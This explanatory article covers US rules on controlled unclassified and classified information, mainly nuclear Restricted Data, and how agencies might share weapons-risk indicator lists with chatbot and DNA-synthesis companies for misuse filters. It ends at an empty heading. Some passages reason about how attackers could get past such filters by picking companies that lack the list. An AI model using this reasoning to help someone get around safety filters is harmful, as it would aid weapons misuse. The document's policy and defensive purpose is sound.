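# Controlled unclassified information and the sharing of safety-relevant lists with companies and laboratories

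## What controlled unclassified information is and how it differs from classified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the United States government does not classify but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits its agencies to protect. It includes federal taxpayer records, technical data on military equipment and information about archaeological sites. It can also include some of the knowledge that companies need to keep their products from being used in weapons work.

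A company that runs a chatbot or makes DNA to order has to pick out the few requests that come from someone trying to build a weapon. To write a filter, its engineers need to know which materials, steps and combinations of questions should raise concern. Many of the people who know this work for governments, under secrecy, and most of the engineers hold no security clearance. If the government classifies the specialists' list, the engineers cannot read it, but if it publishes the list, so can the people the filter should stop. A similar difficulty arose in June 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for AI models with strong hacking abilities. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), agencies will use that process to determine which models qualify for a voluntary government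 review before release. Engineers without a clearance could work on such a model without ever seeing the test the government applies to it.

### Classified information

Most classification rests on *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information*, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation may classify new information. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it, and must fall under one of eight subject headings. Several of these could cover a list of warning signs for weapons work, such as "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. The official must also reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure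 to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage.

The size of the expected damage determines the level:

- **Confidential:** disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security.
- **Secret:** the expected damage is serious.
- **Top Secret:** the expected damage is exceptionally grave.

The order contains no scale for distinguishing serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so much depends on the official's judgement. Under the order, an official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and an official in significant doubt about whether to classify at all must not classify.

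A person must meet three conditions to see classified information. An agency must have found them eligible, which is what people usually mean by a security clearance, and they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. They must also have a need to know, which means that someone in the executive branch has determined that they require the specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorised governmental function. A clearance alone is therefore not enough. An engineer cleared for a defence project could not use that clearance to browse weapons files for ideas about a chatbot filter.

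In an emergency, the order allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people without a clearance when there is an imminent threat to life or when the defence of the homeland requires it. The agency head must keep the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. This exception suits a warning about a particular plot better than a filter that has to run every day on millions of conversations.

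Storage is another obstacle. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, sets the standards. Its notice about combination locks refers to security equipment that the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, has approved for classified material (ISOO, 2026). In a March notice on artificial intelligence, ISOO barred agency staff from entering classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other environments without accreditation for it (ISOO, 2026). Under the executive order, anyone who passes classified information outside the executive branch must ensure equivalent protection there. A commercial filter normally runs on ordinary company servers, so a company with a few cleared employees still could not simply load a classified list into it.

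A separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, classifies nuclear weapons information as Restricted Data. Executive Order 13526 does not override that act, so an official deciding about a nuclear list has to consider both.

### The patchwork before 2010

Agencies used to set their own rules for sensitive information that was not classified. They marked documents with labels such as "For Official Use Only" or "Sensitive But Unclassified", and each agency decided what its markings required. The executive branch used more than 100 such markings, according to ISOO (2016) in its introduction to the rule that replaced them.

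As a result, some sensitive information was not adequately protected, while agencies withheld other information that they could have shared. A recipient who did not recognise the marking on a document could not tell how the sending agency expected it to be handled, and often could not look this up because many agencies did not make their policies public. In *Executive Order 13556, Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), President Obama called this system an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and set up a single programme to replace it.

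The order gave agencies 180 days to review their markings and propose categories of CUI, with the legal basis for each. It also gave the National Archives a year to open a public registry of the approved categories. The National Archives (2011) opened the registry on the day of the deadline, November 4, 2011. The detailed regulation took another five years. Some of the old markings stayed in use even longer. UCOR, a Department of Energy contractor, set September 1, 2026 as its date for moving from "Official Use Only" to the CUI rules, nearly sixteen years after the order.

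### What makes information CUI

The regulation, eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), is Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations and has been in force since November 2016. Its first subpart defines terms and assigns responsibilities. The second covers the registry, safeguarding, access, decontrol (the formal removal of CUI protection) and marking, and the third covers training, waivers, disputes and misuse. The regulation binds executive branch agencies directly and companies through the agreements they sign.

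CUI is unclassified information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for the government or on its behalf. A law, regulation or government-wide policy must also require or permit agencies to control the information.

This last requirement is the main difference from classification. Officials classify a document based on a judgement about harm, but to designate one as CUI they must point to a specific legal text, however much harm they expect. An agency's general power to assess risks and make decisions is not enough. The text can be indirect. Under Part 2002, a statute qualifies if it exempts a type of information from disclosure or makes an agency responsible for protecting it. If biologists at an agency compile a list of dangerous DNA sequences and conclude, perhaps rightly, that nobody should publish it, the list is still not CUI until they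 find an authority that covers it.

The CUI Registry, a public website, lists each approved category with a description, the authorities behind it, the markings to use and any penalties. Agencies may use only the categories in the Registry. If an agency wants to rely on an authority that is not listed, it must submit that authority to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which runs the CUI programme for the National Archives and also oversees classification. ISOO can settle conflicts between categories and choose the markings, but under Executive Order 13556 it may not reject information that meets the legal test. It also arbitrates disputes that the parties cannot settle, and they can appeal its decisions through the Office of Management and Budget to the President.

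Part 2002 still refers to "categories and subcategories", but ISOO dropped the term "subcategories" from the Registry in April 2018, according to the change log in the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*. Agencies now control information by category alone.

### CUI Basic and CUI Specified

Some laws require or permit agencies to protect a type of information without prescribing how. Information covered by such a law is CUI Basic, and agencies handle all of it under one common set of rules. If the law prescribes particular controls, the information is CUI Specified. Agencies then apply those controls and follow the Basic rules for anything the law doesn't address. The controls for CUI Specified may be stricter than the Basic rules or just different from them.

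A single category can contain both. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry for unclassified controlled nuclear information covers certain design and security information about nuclear facilities, materials and weapons, specific to the Department of Energy. It has three authorities behind it:

- a section of the Atomic Energy Act (42 USC 2168), which makes the information Basic and carries penalties;
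- a regulation of the Department of Energy (10 CFR 1017), which makes it Specified and carries penalties of its own;
- a statute on the armed forces (10 USC 128), which makes it Basic and for which the Registry shows no penalty.

An official who marks a document in this category therefore has to know which authority applies, since the banner at the top of the page, the handling rules and the possible sanctions all depend on it. Choosing the category can also take some care, because the National Archives' *CUI Registry* has a related one called General Nuclear, which it describes as information concerning nuclear reactors, materials or security.

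### Who may receive it

Under Part 2002, agencies should allow access to CUI when that access complies with the law that established the category, furthers a lawful government purpose, is not restricted by a dissemination control (a marking that limits who may receive the information) and does not break any other law. A lawful government purpose is any activity that the government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authorities or those of bodies such as state and local police.

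CUI does not generally require a clearance. When a commenter on the draft regulation suggested fixed criteria for who may hold CUI, ISOO declined to set any, giving US citizenship and clearances as examples of such criteria. It thought agencies and their missions differ too much for a universal rule to work. In principle, then, an uncleared engineer or a foreign national may receive a CUI list unless the law behind the category or a dissemination control excludes them.

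It is less obvious whether a company's own misuse filter serves a lawful government purpose. The definition is broad, and an agency whose mission includes preventing the spread of weapons has a good argument that helping a company recognise weapons work is part of that mission. But the agency decides, and Part 2002 creates no enforceable rights, so a company cannot demand a list, even if it thinks it would make good use of it.

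### The three kinds of information compared

The table sets classified information and CUI beside information that anyone may read.

| | Classified information | CUI | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal authority** | Executive Order 13526, or the Atomic Energy Act for Restricted Data | Executive Order 13556 and 32 CFR Part 2002, together with the law, regulation or government-wide policy behind the category | None needed |
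| **Test** | An authorised official expects disclosure to damage national security and can identify or describe the damage | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits control, and the Registry lists the category | An agency has released it, or it was public already |
| **Who may see it** | People with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know | People whose access furthers a lawful government purpose, unless the underlying law or a dissemination control excludes them | Anyone |
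| **Where it may be stored** | Approved security equipment and accredited computer systems | A controlled area, or behind at least one physical barrier; computer systems that meet federal standards for CUI | Anywhere |
| **Penalty for disclosure** | Reprimand, suspension, dismissal or loss of access under the order; civil and criminal penalties under other laws | Depends on the law behind the category; agencies may also discipline their own staff where they have the authority | None |
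| **How protection ends** | An official declassifies it, or a set date or event arrives; records of permanent historical value become declassified automatically after 25 years, with exemptions | The agency that designated it decontrols it, a set date or event arrives, or the law no longer requires control | Does not apply |

The penalties for disclosing CUI depend on the category of information. They can be severe for unclassified controlled nuclear information, where the warning statement in DoD's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information* refers to civil and criminal sanctions under the Atomic Energy Act. If the law for a category contains no penalty, the CUI programme does not add one. ISOO (2026) confirmed in September guidance that sanctions follow the law, regulation or policy for the particular information.

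Classified information and CUI also have different time limits. An official who classifies something must set a date or event for declassification. If no earlier date is suitable, the usual period is ten years, which the official can extend to 25. A few kinds of information, including key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, can stay classified much longer. CUI has no standard period. Agencies should decontrol it as soon as practicable once it no longer needs protection, and ISOO's September guidance requires them to identify a decontrol date or event for all CUI.

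Classified information and CUI both stay protected after a leak. If a controlled list appears on a website, the company that received it from the government still has to handle its own copy as CUI, even though the people whom the list concerns can now read it. An agency that decontrols a document still has to decide separately whether to release it, so a document that is neither classified nor CUI may still not be public.

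### Sharing as well as protection

CUI is meant to make authorised sharing possible as well as to protect information, so it is not just a weaker form of secrecy. ISOO wanted standard controls to serve both goals but said the goals may compete. The draft regulation drew 245 individual comments. Some asked for tighter controls and some for looser ones, and ISOO rejected both kinds of request.

Universities and research bodies were among the critics. They argued that the computer security standard for CUI outside government would cost them a great deal, because they had built their networks for openness and easy collaboration. ISOO answered that the government still has a duty to protect information after sharing it, and that agencies can share more, and more easily, with recipients who protect it to the same level. This answer is reasonable, but it leaves the cost with the recipient, and a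 small company with no government contracts may decide that the information is not worth the expense.

Several of the detailed rules favour sharing. Agencies must use dissemination controls judiciously, and an official who still has significant doubt about applying one after consulting the designating agency's policy should leave it off. Only the agency that designated the information may add such a control, so a cautious recipient cannot restrict sharing further on its own authority. Similarly, Executive Order 13556 bars officials from designating information as CUI if there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies. ISOO's September 2026 guidance again paired protection with sharing, and included "critical stakeholders outside of government" among those with whom agencies should be able to share efficiently. A companion notice issued the same day (ISOO, 2026) links the rules on waivers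 to an executive order against information silos.

In practice, officials do not always mark CUI correctly. Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026) describes complaints that contractors made when the Department of Defense asked for comments on its cybersecurity certification scheme. Contractors reported too many markings on some documents and none on others that needed them. The Office of Advocacy, an independent office within the Small Business Administration, wrote that the department had in some cases treated publicly available information as CUI. Alex Major, a government contracts lawyer, described officials who put CUI markings on all their emails by default and could not always name a law that justified them. Contractors have an interest in cheaper rules, but several audits, including one by the department's own inspector general in 2026, found the same marking failures.

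Part of the trouble is that the Registry now contains more than 100 types of CUI, about as many as there were markings before the reform. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because each category now has a public entry and a legal basis, and the Basic ones share a single set of rules. Still, Sandeep Kathuria, another government contracts lawyer, told Federal News Network that the system is too complex and that a new executive order should consolidate it. As of September 2026, the 2010 order and Part 2002 remained the basis of ISOO's guidance.

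### "Controlled" in everyday use

People in companies and laboratories often call material "controlled but not classified" when they mean only that they do not share it with everyone. Such material may or may not be CUI, and whether it is affects who can enforce the restriction.

Part 2002 excludes from CUI any information that a private organisation holds in its own systems, that did not come from an agency, and that was not created or held for one. For example, if a company's own biologists use published literature to draw up a list of topics that its chatbot should refuse to discuss, the list is not CUI, even if the company locks it away and makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements. Any restriction on the list comes from the company's contracts and policies.

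The list could be CUI if the same biologists made it under a government contract, because companies can create CUI on the government's behalf. A category in the Registry would still have to cover it. The lawyer Michael Lowell told Federal News Network that a contractor may have to make difficult judgements about its own reports and drawings if the contract does not make clear which types of information the government expects to be CUI.

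A marking alone does not determine whether information is CUI. "For Official Use Only" on an old document no longer shows that the information is protected. Information that qualifies as CUI remains CUI without a marking and must still be handled carefully. Under the regulation's definition, an agency that marks information as CUI when it does not qualify is misusing the system. A company that receives such a document in good faith can challenge the marking, even anonymously, but should keep protecting the document as marked until the agency responds.

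## Deciding whether a list has to be classified

Before an agency can share a list of warning signs as CUI, it must establish that the list contains no classified information. The rules for nuclear subjects under the Atomic Energy Act show most clearly how such a review works, because they are public and unusually specific about how much detail a document may contain.

### Restricted Data

President Harry Truman signed the first Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The act gave sole authority over this information to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose successor is the Department of Energy.

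Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information on these subjects becomes Restricted Data only if officials can reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk to the common defence and security. This is less absolute than the definition of Restricted Data, which is often called "born secret" because it covers all data on these subjects from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has seen it. The Director of the department's Office of Classification makes the decision after considering, among other things, how widely known the information is, whether it would help another country or terrorists to develop a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion or economic growth. As under Executive Order 13526, information is not classified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it.

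Until the Director decides, however, anyone who holds the information must protect it as at least Secret, even if it is only a new list entry whose classification is in doubt. The Department of Energy raised this minimum from Confidential in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), on the grounds that most Restricted Data is Secret.

The 1946 act did not distinguish between how a weapon works and how the armed forces use it. Everyone who handled either kind of information needed the same "Q" clearance, and military staff changed posts too often to wait for one. When Congress revised the act in 1954, it created a category called Formerly Restricted Data for information that mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. Despite its name, this information is still classified, and the Departments of Energy and Defense control it jointly. The Department of Energy and the Director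 of National Intelligence can also move information about other countries' nuclear programmes out of Restricted Data and into a third category, so that intelligence agencies can use it. A list of signs that a foreign government is building a weapon might draw on all three categories.

None of this information is declassified automatically, however old it is. The Department of Energy can declassify Restricted Data itself, but it needs the Department of Defense's agreement to declassify Formerly Restricted Data. *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the Department of Energy to review its classification guides at least every five years to check that the facts in them still need protection. Members of the public can also propose declassification, but those without access may have trouble describing what they want released.

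After a leak, the department will consider declassification if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough, but in the meantime people with access must not confirm that the published information is accurate or that it is classified. The regulation's reason is that a comment can do more damage than the original publication. A specialist compiling a list of warning signs might copy a detail from a public website and assume that it is safe to share, but putting it on an official list may confirm that the website is right. The specialist must therefore submit for review any document that reuses potentially classified material from open literature.

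### Knowledge produced outside the government

Unlike Executive Order 13526, the Atomic Energy Act is not limited to government information. The Department of Energy holds that it can classify nuclear information that private people produce without a government contract. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make this decision, and they must make it in writing and may not delegate it. The department must then announce in the Federal Register that it has made the decision, but it need not give details.

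In principle, the government could thus classify part of a list of nuclear warning signs that a company had written from textbooks. The argument for this power is that a working weapon design is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. One objection is that the power restricts free speech by letting the government forbid people to publish their own ideas. A practical objection appears in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) by Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee. Quist noted that the rules for Restricted Data do not explicitly require the government to control the information, but thought it would generally be futile to classify information whose spread the government could not control.

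The practical objection seems strong for a list based on textbooks, because anyone can read the same books, but it is weaker for a discovery that only one company has made. In either case, a company would be unwise to assume that the act doesn't cover its nuclear work just because no government information went into it.

### Who reviews the list, and against what

The Director of the Office of Classification decides whether a fact is Restricted Data. An RD Derivative Classifier, trained to apply the Director's decisions, usually decides whether a particular document contains such a fact. The Code of Federal Regulations requires most of these classifiers to have a written appointment and limits all of them to subjects they know professionally. A classifier who knows only reactors could not clear entries about weapon design, so a broad list may need several reviewers. Employees of government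 contractors can hold the role, so a national laboratory may be able to review its own staff's list.

If the agency plans to publish the list, the Department of Energy must review it. The Department of Defense can also review Formerly Restricted Data. If the list will go only to a company that agrees to protect it, review by a derivative classifier is enough. An agency that might publish the list later would benefit from asking for the fuller review at the start.

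The classifier compares the list with a classification guide, a document that records which facts in a field are classified and at what level. The classifier can also use a bulletin that updates the guide or an earlier classified document with a marking on each paragraph. Agencies must limit even unclassified guides to people with a need to know, so engineers at a company usually can't check a list themselves or find out how close an entry came to being classified.

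If no guide covers an entry, the classifier must ask the official who manages Restricted Data at the agency, who may know of other guidance. If there is none, the question goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director has 30 days to determine whether existing guidance covers the information, and 90 days from receiving the document to report a decision on anything new. For a list about a recent technique, this process could take three months, and the technique may spread in that time.

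Until a draft is reviewed, its author must also protect it at the highest classification level its contents might turn out to have. A scientist who starts a nuclear-related list in an ordinary email may therefore break the rules, even if they plan to have it cleared later.

### How much detail an entry can contain

A subject is rarely secret as a whole, so the classifier has to decide whether each entry reveals a protected fact. The Code of Federal Regulations contains presumptions that officials use as a starting point when they consider new information. Many of these presumptions treat general statements about a subject as unclassified and specific ones as classified.

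| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| **Production of nuclear material** | General descriptions of a process and the theory behind it | Details of the critical steps or components |
| **Materials** | Properties of uranium, plutonium and most of their compounds at standard temperature and pressure | Properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, if they are mainly useful for weapon design |
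| **Explosive power** | The range into which a US test fell, such as "less than 20 kilotons" | The specific yields of weapons |
| **Weapon safety** | The fact that weapons have certain safety features | The weapons' vulnerability to sabotage or unauthorised use |
| **Reactors** | Civilian power reactors | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need |

Basic science is also presumed unclassified. These are only presumptions, and officials can depart from them in a particular case.

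An invented example shows what this means for a filter. A government keeps its valuables in vaults with a lock called the Alder. Below −12°C, a brass pin inside the lock shrinks enough to release the bolt. The government wants a chatbot company to notice people who are trying to exploit this flaw. The lock is public knowledge, and the manufacturer tells owners in the manual to keep it warm but doesn't explain why. A specialist could describe the warning sign at four levels of detail.

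| Level | Entry on the list | Reviewer's decision | What the filter loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Topic** | Questions about the Alder lock | Unclassified, because the lock is public | Everything, since the engineers do not know that the lock matters |
| **Relation** | Questions that connect the lock with cold | Unclassified, because the manual makes the same connection | The difference between a thief and an owner who has lost a key |
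| **Threshold** | Questions about cooling the lock below −12°C | Classified, because the temperature shows how to exploit the flaw | The difference between deliberate cooling and ordinary worries about frost |
| **Reason** | The cold shrinks a brass pin, which releases the bolt | Classified, because it explains the flaw | The ability to recognise other routes, such as questions about shrinking the pin that never mention cold |

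The reviewer would draw the line between the relation and the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people ask the chatbot about the lock in one month, 200 of them mention cold, and five ask about temperatures below −12°C. A filter given only the topic would flag all 10,000 conversations. Adding the relation would reduce that to 200, which a small team could read, and adding the threshold would reduce it to five.

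Where the line falls depends on what the public already knows. If the manual did not mention cold, the relation alone would reveal the flaw. The reviewer would then have to cut the list back to the topic, leaving the company with 10,000 flagged conversations and no way to sort them.

A reviewer has options besides deleting an entry. The specialist could replace the exact temperature with a range such as "well below freezing", much as officials give the yield range of a nuclear test. Some owners with frost problems would still set off the filter, but fewer than before. The agency could also move the threshold and the reason into a classified addendum, which the nuclear rules recommend when it is important to keep as much as possible public or to simplify handling. Cleared staff could use the addendum to test the filter without showing it to the engineers who build the filter.

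### When harmless entries add up

A list can reveal a secret even if none of its entries does. Suppose the specialist removes the relation from the lock list and writes three separate entries: the Alder lock, freezer sprays, and the contraction of brass. Anyone can read about all three in a library. Listed together under the heading "Signs that someone is trying to open a vault", they nearly explain the flaw.

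The nuclear rules distinguish two ways this can happen. In an **association**, two or more facts combine in a specific way to make a classified statement, as in the lock list. In a **compilation**, a large number of items, often similar, become sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a derivative classifier to classify an association. For a compilation, the classifier needs a guide that covers the point, and without one the decision on Restricted Data goes to the Director of the Office of Classification. Officials never mark the individual paragraphs of a document classified as a compilation, so a recipient cannot extract the harmless parts by looking for paragraphs marked unclassified.

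Experts have long disagreed about compilations. Quist argued that if every item is truly unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance, the collection should be unclassified too. An adversary could put the same items together independently, so secrecy would burden the government without any benefit. He based this on what he called the keystone principle, that nobody can divide a classified fact into pieces that are all unclassified. If a collection reveals a secret, someone should have classified at least one of its items earlier.

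The court cases that Quist reviewed did not settle the matter. In 1976 a federal court ordered the Department of Defense to release the unclassified entries in a list of research report titles. The department had classified the list because the titles together showed the direction of its research. In *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, a reporter had asked for readiness ratings for all 168 of the army's major combat units. A lower court ordered their release, partly because different people could have requested the ratings one at a time, but in 1982 an appeals court accepted the army's argument that the whole set was more sensitive than its parts. Quist thought the decision rested mainly on the army's evidence that it had always treated the ratings as classified.

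Quist's rule gives little assurance that a risk-indicator list can stay unclassified, because he made an exception for compilers who add expert judgement. If a specialist selects the reliable or important items from a larger body of public material, the selection is new information, and officials may classify it if it reveals something secret. A risk-indicator list is such a selection. If a textbook mentions 50 materials and a weapons specialist lists four of them, the reader learns which ones matter. The current regulation is broader than Quist's rule, since a list's selection or completeness can be enough to classify it even when every item is unclassified.

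The reviewer should read the list as a capable adversary would. Quist held that a classifier must always assume that the reader is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything already public about it. Under this test, it doesn't matter whether most readers would miss a pattern in the list.

### Unclassified controlled nuclear information

A nuclear list that contains nothing classified may still be unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI), the CUI category that section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act protects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2022) contains the Department of Energy's rules. Information is UCNI only if it meets all of these conditions:

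- It is government information about atomic energy defence programmes.
- It concerns the design of certain nuclear facilities, the security of those facilities or of nuclear material, or weapon information that was once Restricted Data.
- Officials can reasonably expect its unauthorised spread to harm public safety or national security significantly, by making it significantly more likely that someone will illegally produce a nuclear weapon, or steal, divert or sabotage nuclear material, equipment or facilities.
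- It does not fall under an exemption, such as the one for basic scientific information.

Under the condition about former Restricted Data, an entry on a list of warning signs could be UCNI if it describes a weapon component that the government once classified and later declassified. An entry from science that was never classified probably isn't UCNI, unless it concerns facilities or security. One list may well contain both kinds of entry. Officials can't control a document as UCNI once it is widely available to the public, but they can still control the same information in a different document that isn't widely available.

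As with most CUI, a recipient does not require a clearance, but must need the information for official duties or other government-authorised activities, and must belong to one of several groups. These include employees of government contractors and members of an organisation with a formal government agreement, such as a cooperative research agreement. An AI company could qualify by signing such an agreement. Its foreign employees could qualify too, though the Secretary of Energy may impose extra controls on people who are not US citizens.

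People with this routine access may pass the information to others who meet the same conditions. Anyone else can apply in writing for limited access to specific information. The department considers how sensitive the information is and how likely the applicant is to leak it or use it illegally, and should reply within 30 days. A person with limited access may not share the information with anyone, so this route would suit an individual adviser better than a team of engineers.

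The maximum civil penalty for breaking the UCNI rules rose to $337,966 per violation under the Department of Energy's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2024). That still appears to be the maximum, because the White House budget office (OMB) told agencies in its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* not to make the usual yearly increase. A lapse in government funding had left the office without price data for October 2025. Violations can also lead to criminal prosecution under section 223 of the act. A careless transfer counts as unauthorised dissemination, just as a deliberate one does. The Secretary can also order a company to correct a practice that breaks no rule but creates a risk of disclosure, and can fine the company if it disobeys.

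### The Energy Department's public key word list

The government has published one list that points towards nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) is for government staff, many of them not nuclear specialists, who write or review classified documents. They mainly need it when they declassify old records. In the late 1990s Congress required agencies to check such records page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, unless a set of files was highly unlikely to contain either.

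The book describes the subject areas in which nuclear secrets occur. It then lists key words and phrases alphabetically over 17 pages, followed by the names of sites, organisations and people connected with the nuclear programme. If a reviewer finds these terms used in context in a classified document that has no nuclear marking, the reviewer should refer the document to the Department of Energy. The reviewer does not have to decide whether anything in it is secret, or even know the difference between the two kinds of data. The department warns in the book's statement of purpose that the book "will not help you determine what is and what isn't classified."

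This limitation makes the list safe to publish. From a key word, a reader can learn that documents on a subject sometimes contain secrets, but not which statement in a document is secret, whether that statement is true, or what value a measurement has. Likewise, the first row of the lock table only names the lock. Alphabetical order also helps, because it separates related terms and does not show which ones matter most.

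The list is only a partial precedent for a chatbot filter. It shows that the department considers some pointers to secret subjects safe for anyone to read, but not that such pointers make a good filter. The reviewers start with documents that are already classified, so a nuclear term is a fairly strong sign, and a specialist at the department makes the final decision. Most of a chatbot's users are members of the public, including students who use the same words in their homework, and no company could send every such conversation to a nuclear specialist. The key words also identify the subject of a conversation, but a company needs to recognise the user's purpose.

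### How errors show

The company will probably notice if a list is too vague. Its engineers can run the filter on questions from physics courses, museum visitors and power station workers, and count how many it flags. If it flags students about as often as it flags test questions from specialists posing as weapon builders, the company has learned little from the list beyond the topic. The engineers may then want to add their own guesses about which questions are dangerous. If they do this under a government contract, they should send the additions for review too, because a good guess combined with an official entry may reveal classified information.

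A list that reveals too much is harder to detect, since the people who learn from it have no reason to report the problem. The best check is to ask a cleared specialist who did not write the list what a skilled outsider could infer from it. An uncleared expert would be a more realistic reader, but would learn any secret the list gave away.

A specialist reading the list would look for uneven detail. If most steps in a process have one entry and a single step has nine, the reader can guess which step is difficult. An exact figure among vague descriptions also attracts attention, as does the absence of a topic that any textbook would include. Deleting a sensitive entry can therefore make matters worse by leaving a gap in an otherwise complete list. It may be safer to describe every step at the same general level, even if a filter that uses the list then flags more innocent questions.

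The order of the entries can also reveal information. In a 1978 case that Quist described, a court allowed the National Security Council to withhold a list of its study titles, including the unclassified ones, because their sequence and dates showed what had concerned the government and when. The court did not decide whether the requester could have the unclassified titles in scrambled order. An agency that updates a list of warning signs faces a similar problem, since a recipient can compare two versions and see what the specialists have recently begun to worry about.

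## Choosing whether to publish a list, control it or withhold it

Even when reviewers have found nothing classified in a list, the agency that owns it has to decide whether to publish it, share it with chosen recipients under controls, or keep it inside the government. The Department of Energy could publish its key word list because the words reveal so little. The choice is harder for a list detailed enough to make a good filter, because an attacker could use the same detail.

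### The case for each choice

Publication exposes a list to criticism. In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, studied whether the United States should restrict scientific communication to keep technology from the Soviet Union. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, argued that only open review can ensure that researchers avoid logical errors and wrong paths. A list of warning signs can contain errors too. If a specialist includes a harmless chemical by mistake and only six companies receive the list, their engineers probably won't notice, and their filters will keep flagging innocent customers.

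A published list also spreads easily, because a small company, a foreign one or a university laboratory can use it without signing an agreement or building a secure computer system. The main US export rules for civilian technology exempt published information, so nobody has to work out whether showing the list to a foreign colleague counts as an export under those rules. But an agency can't take back a list once it has published it.

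Controlling a list denies attackers a guide to what specialists consider important and which questions to avoid if they want to get past a filter. Even delaying access may help. At a workshop for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan suggested temporarily slowing access to dangerous information from biological research as an alternative to releasing it at once.

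Withholding removes the risk that a company will leak the list. It suits lists that would greatly help attackers and that few companies could use. With other lists, it leaves companies to guess what is on them. Withholding also doesn't guarantee that an unclassified list will stay secret. As the National Academies committee explained, the Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's unclassified records, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies.

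Only publication is irreversible, so a cautious agency may want to withhold the list at first and widen access later. But companies may already be receiving requests from people who want to build weapons, and until they get the list, they have to guess what their filters should block.

### A simple model of leaks and coverage

Some arithmetic helps show how the number of recipients affects the choice. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of how often companies leak.

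Suppose each recipient has a probability p of leaking the list in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of N recipients leaks it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 2%, the chance of at least one leak is 2% with one recipient, 9.6% with five, 33% with twenty and 87% with a hundred.

Holding the list for longer raises the risk of a leak in the same way as adding recipients. Twenty recipients who hold it for five years have as many chances to leak it as a hundred who hold it for one, so the risk is again 87%. Better security can offset this. If each of the twenty halves its annual risk to 1%, the chance of a leak within a year falls from 33% to 18%, about the same as if the agency had halved the number of recipients to ten.

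The benefit of sharing grows differently. Suppose 20 companies sell equally good versions of a service that a weapon builder could use, and any company with the list can stop every attacker who approaches it. The number of attackers stopped then depends on how hard they look for a company without the list.

| Companies with the list, out of 20 | Chance of a leak within a year | Attackers stopped if each tries one company at random | Attackers stopped if each tries three | Attackers stopped if each knows who lacks the list |
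|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% | 11% | 0% |
| 15 | 26% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| 19 | 32% | 95% | 85% | 0% |
| 20 | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Against careless attackers, each new recipient adds the same amount of protection. Against persistent ones, most of the protection comes when the last few companies receive the list, but the list can leak as soon as one company has it. An agency that gives the list to ten companies takes on more than half the leak risk of giving it to all twenty, but stops only one in nine of the attackers who try three companies. Before sharing the list, an agency that expects persistent attackers should have a plan for reaching nearly every company.

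Real markets are less even than this. If only three of the 20 companies sell something good enough for a weapon builder, giving the list to those three protects almost as well as giving it to all 20, and the chance of a leak is about 6%. The agency should therefore first ask which companies an attacker would consider.

The Corson panel applied similar reasoning to countries. One of its four conditions for restricting university research was that the United States had to be the only source of the technology, unless the other possible sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls. A later committee on biotechnology, which wrote the 2004 Fink Report, thought American oversight of research would give little protection unless other countries adopted it too.

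The companies' risks may not be independent. For example, if all twenty store the list with the same cloud provider, and that provider is the only weak point, the chance of a leak could be 2% instead of 33%. But a single break-in would then expose every copy, and a provider holding so much sensitive material might attract more attackers, which would raise its risk.

Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the list. Suppose nineteen companies each have a 1% risk of leaking it and a twentieth has a 20% risk. The chance of a leak is 34%, and it falls to 17% if the agency leaves out the careless company. But that company then has no list, so a well-informed attacker will go there. If the company is willing, helping it improve its security would be better than excluding it.

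Recipients may also be hard to count. Employees move between competitors, and companies may pass the list to partners. Each new holder also makes it more likely that attackers will hear of the list and try to steal it, so p can rise with N. One way to reduce the number of copies is to keep the list in one place and let companies check requests against it without reading it, as some DNA screening systems do.

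### Publishing the names and controlling the details

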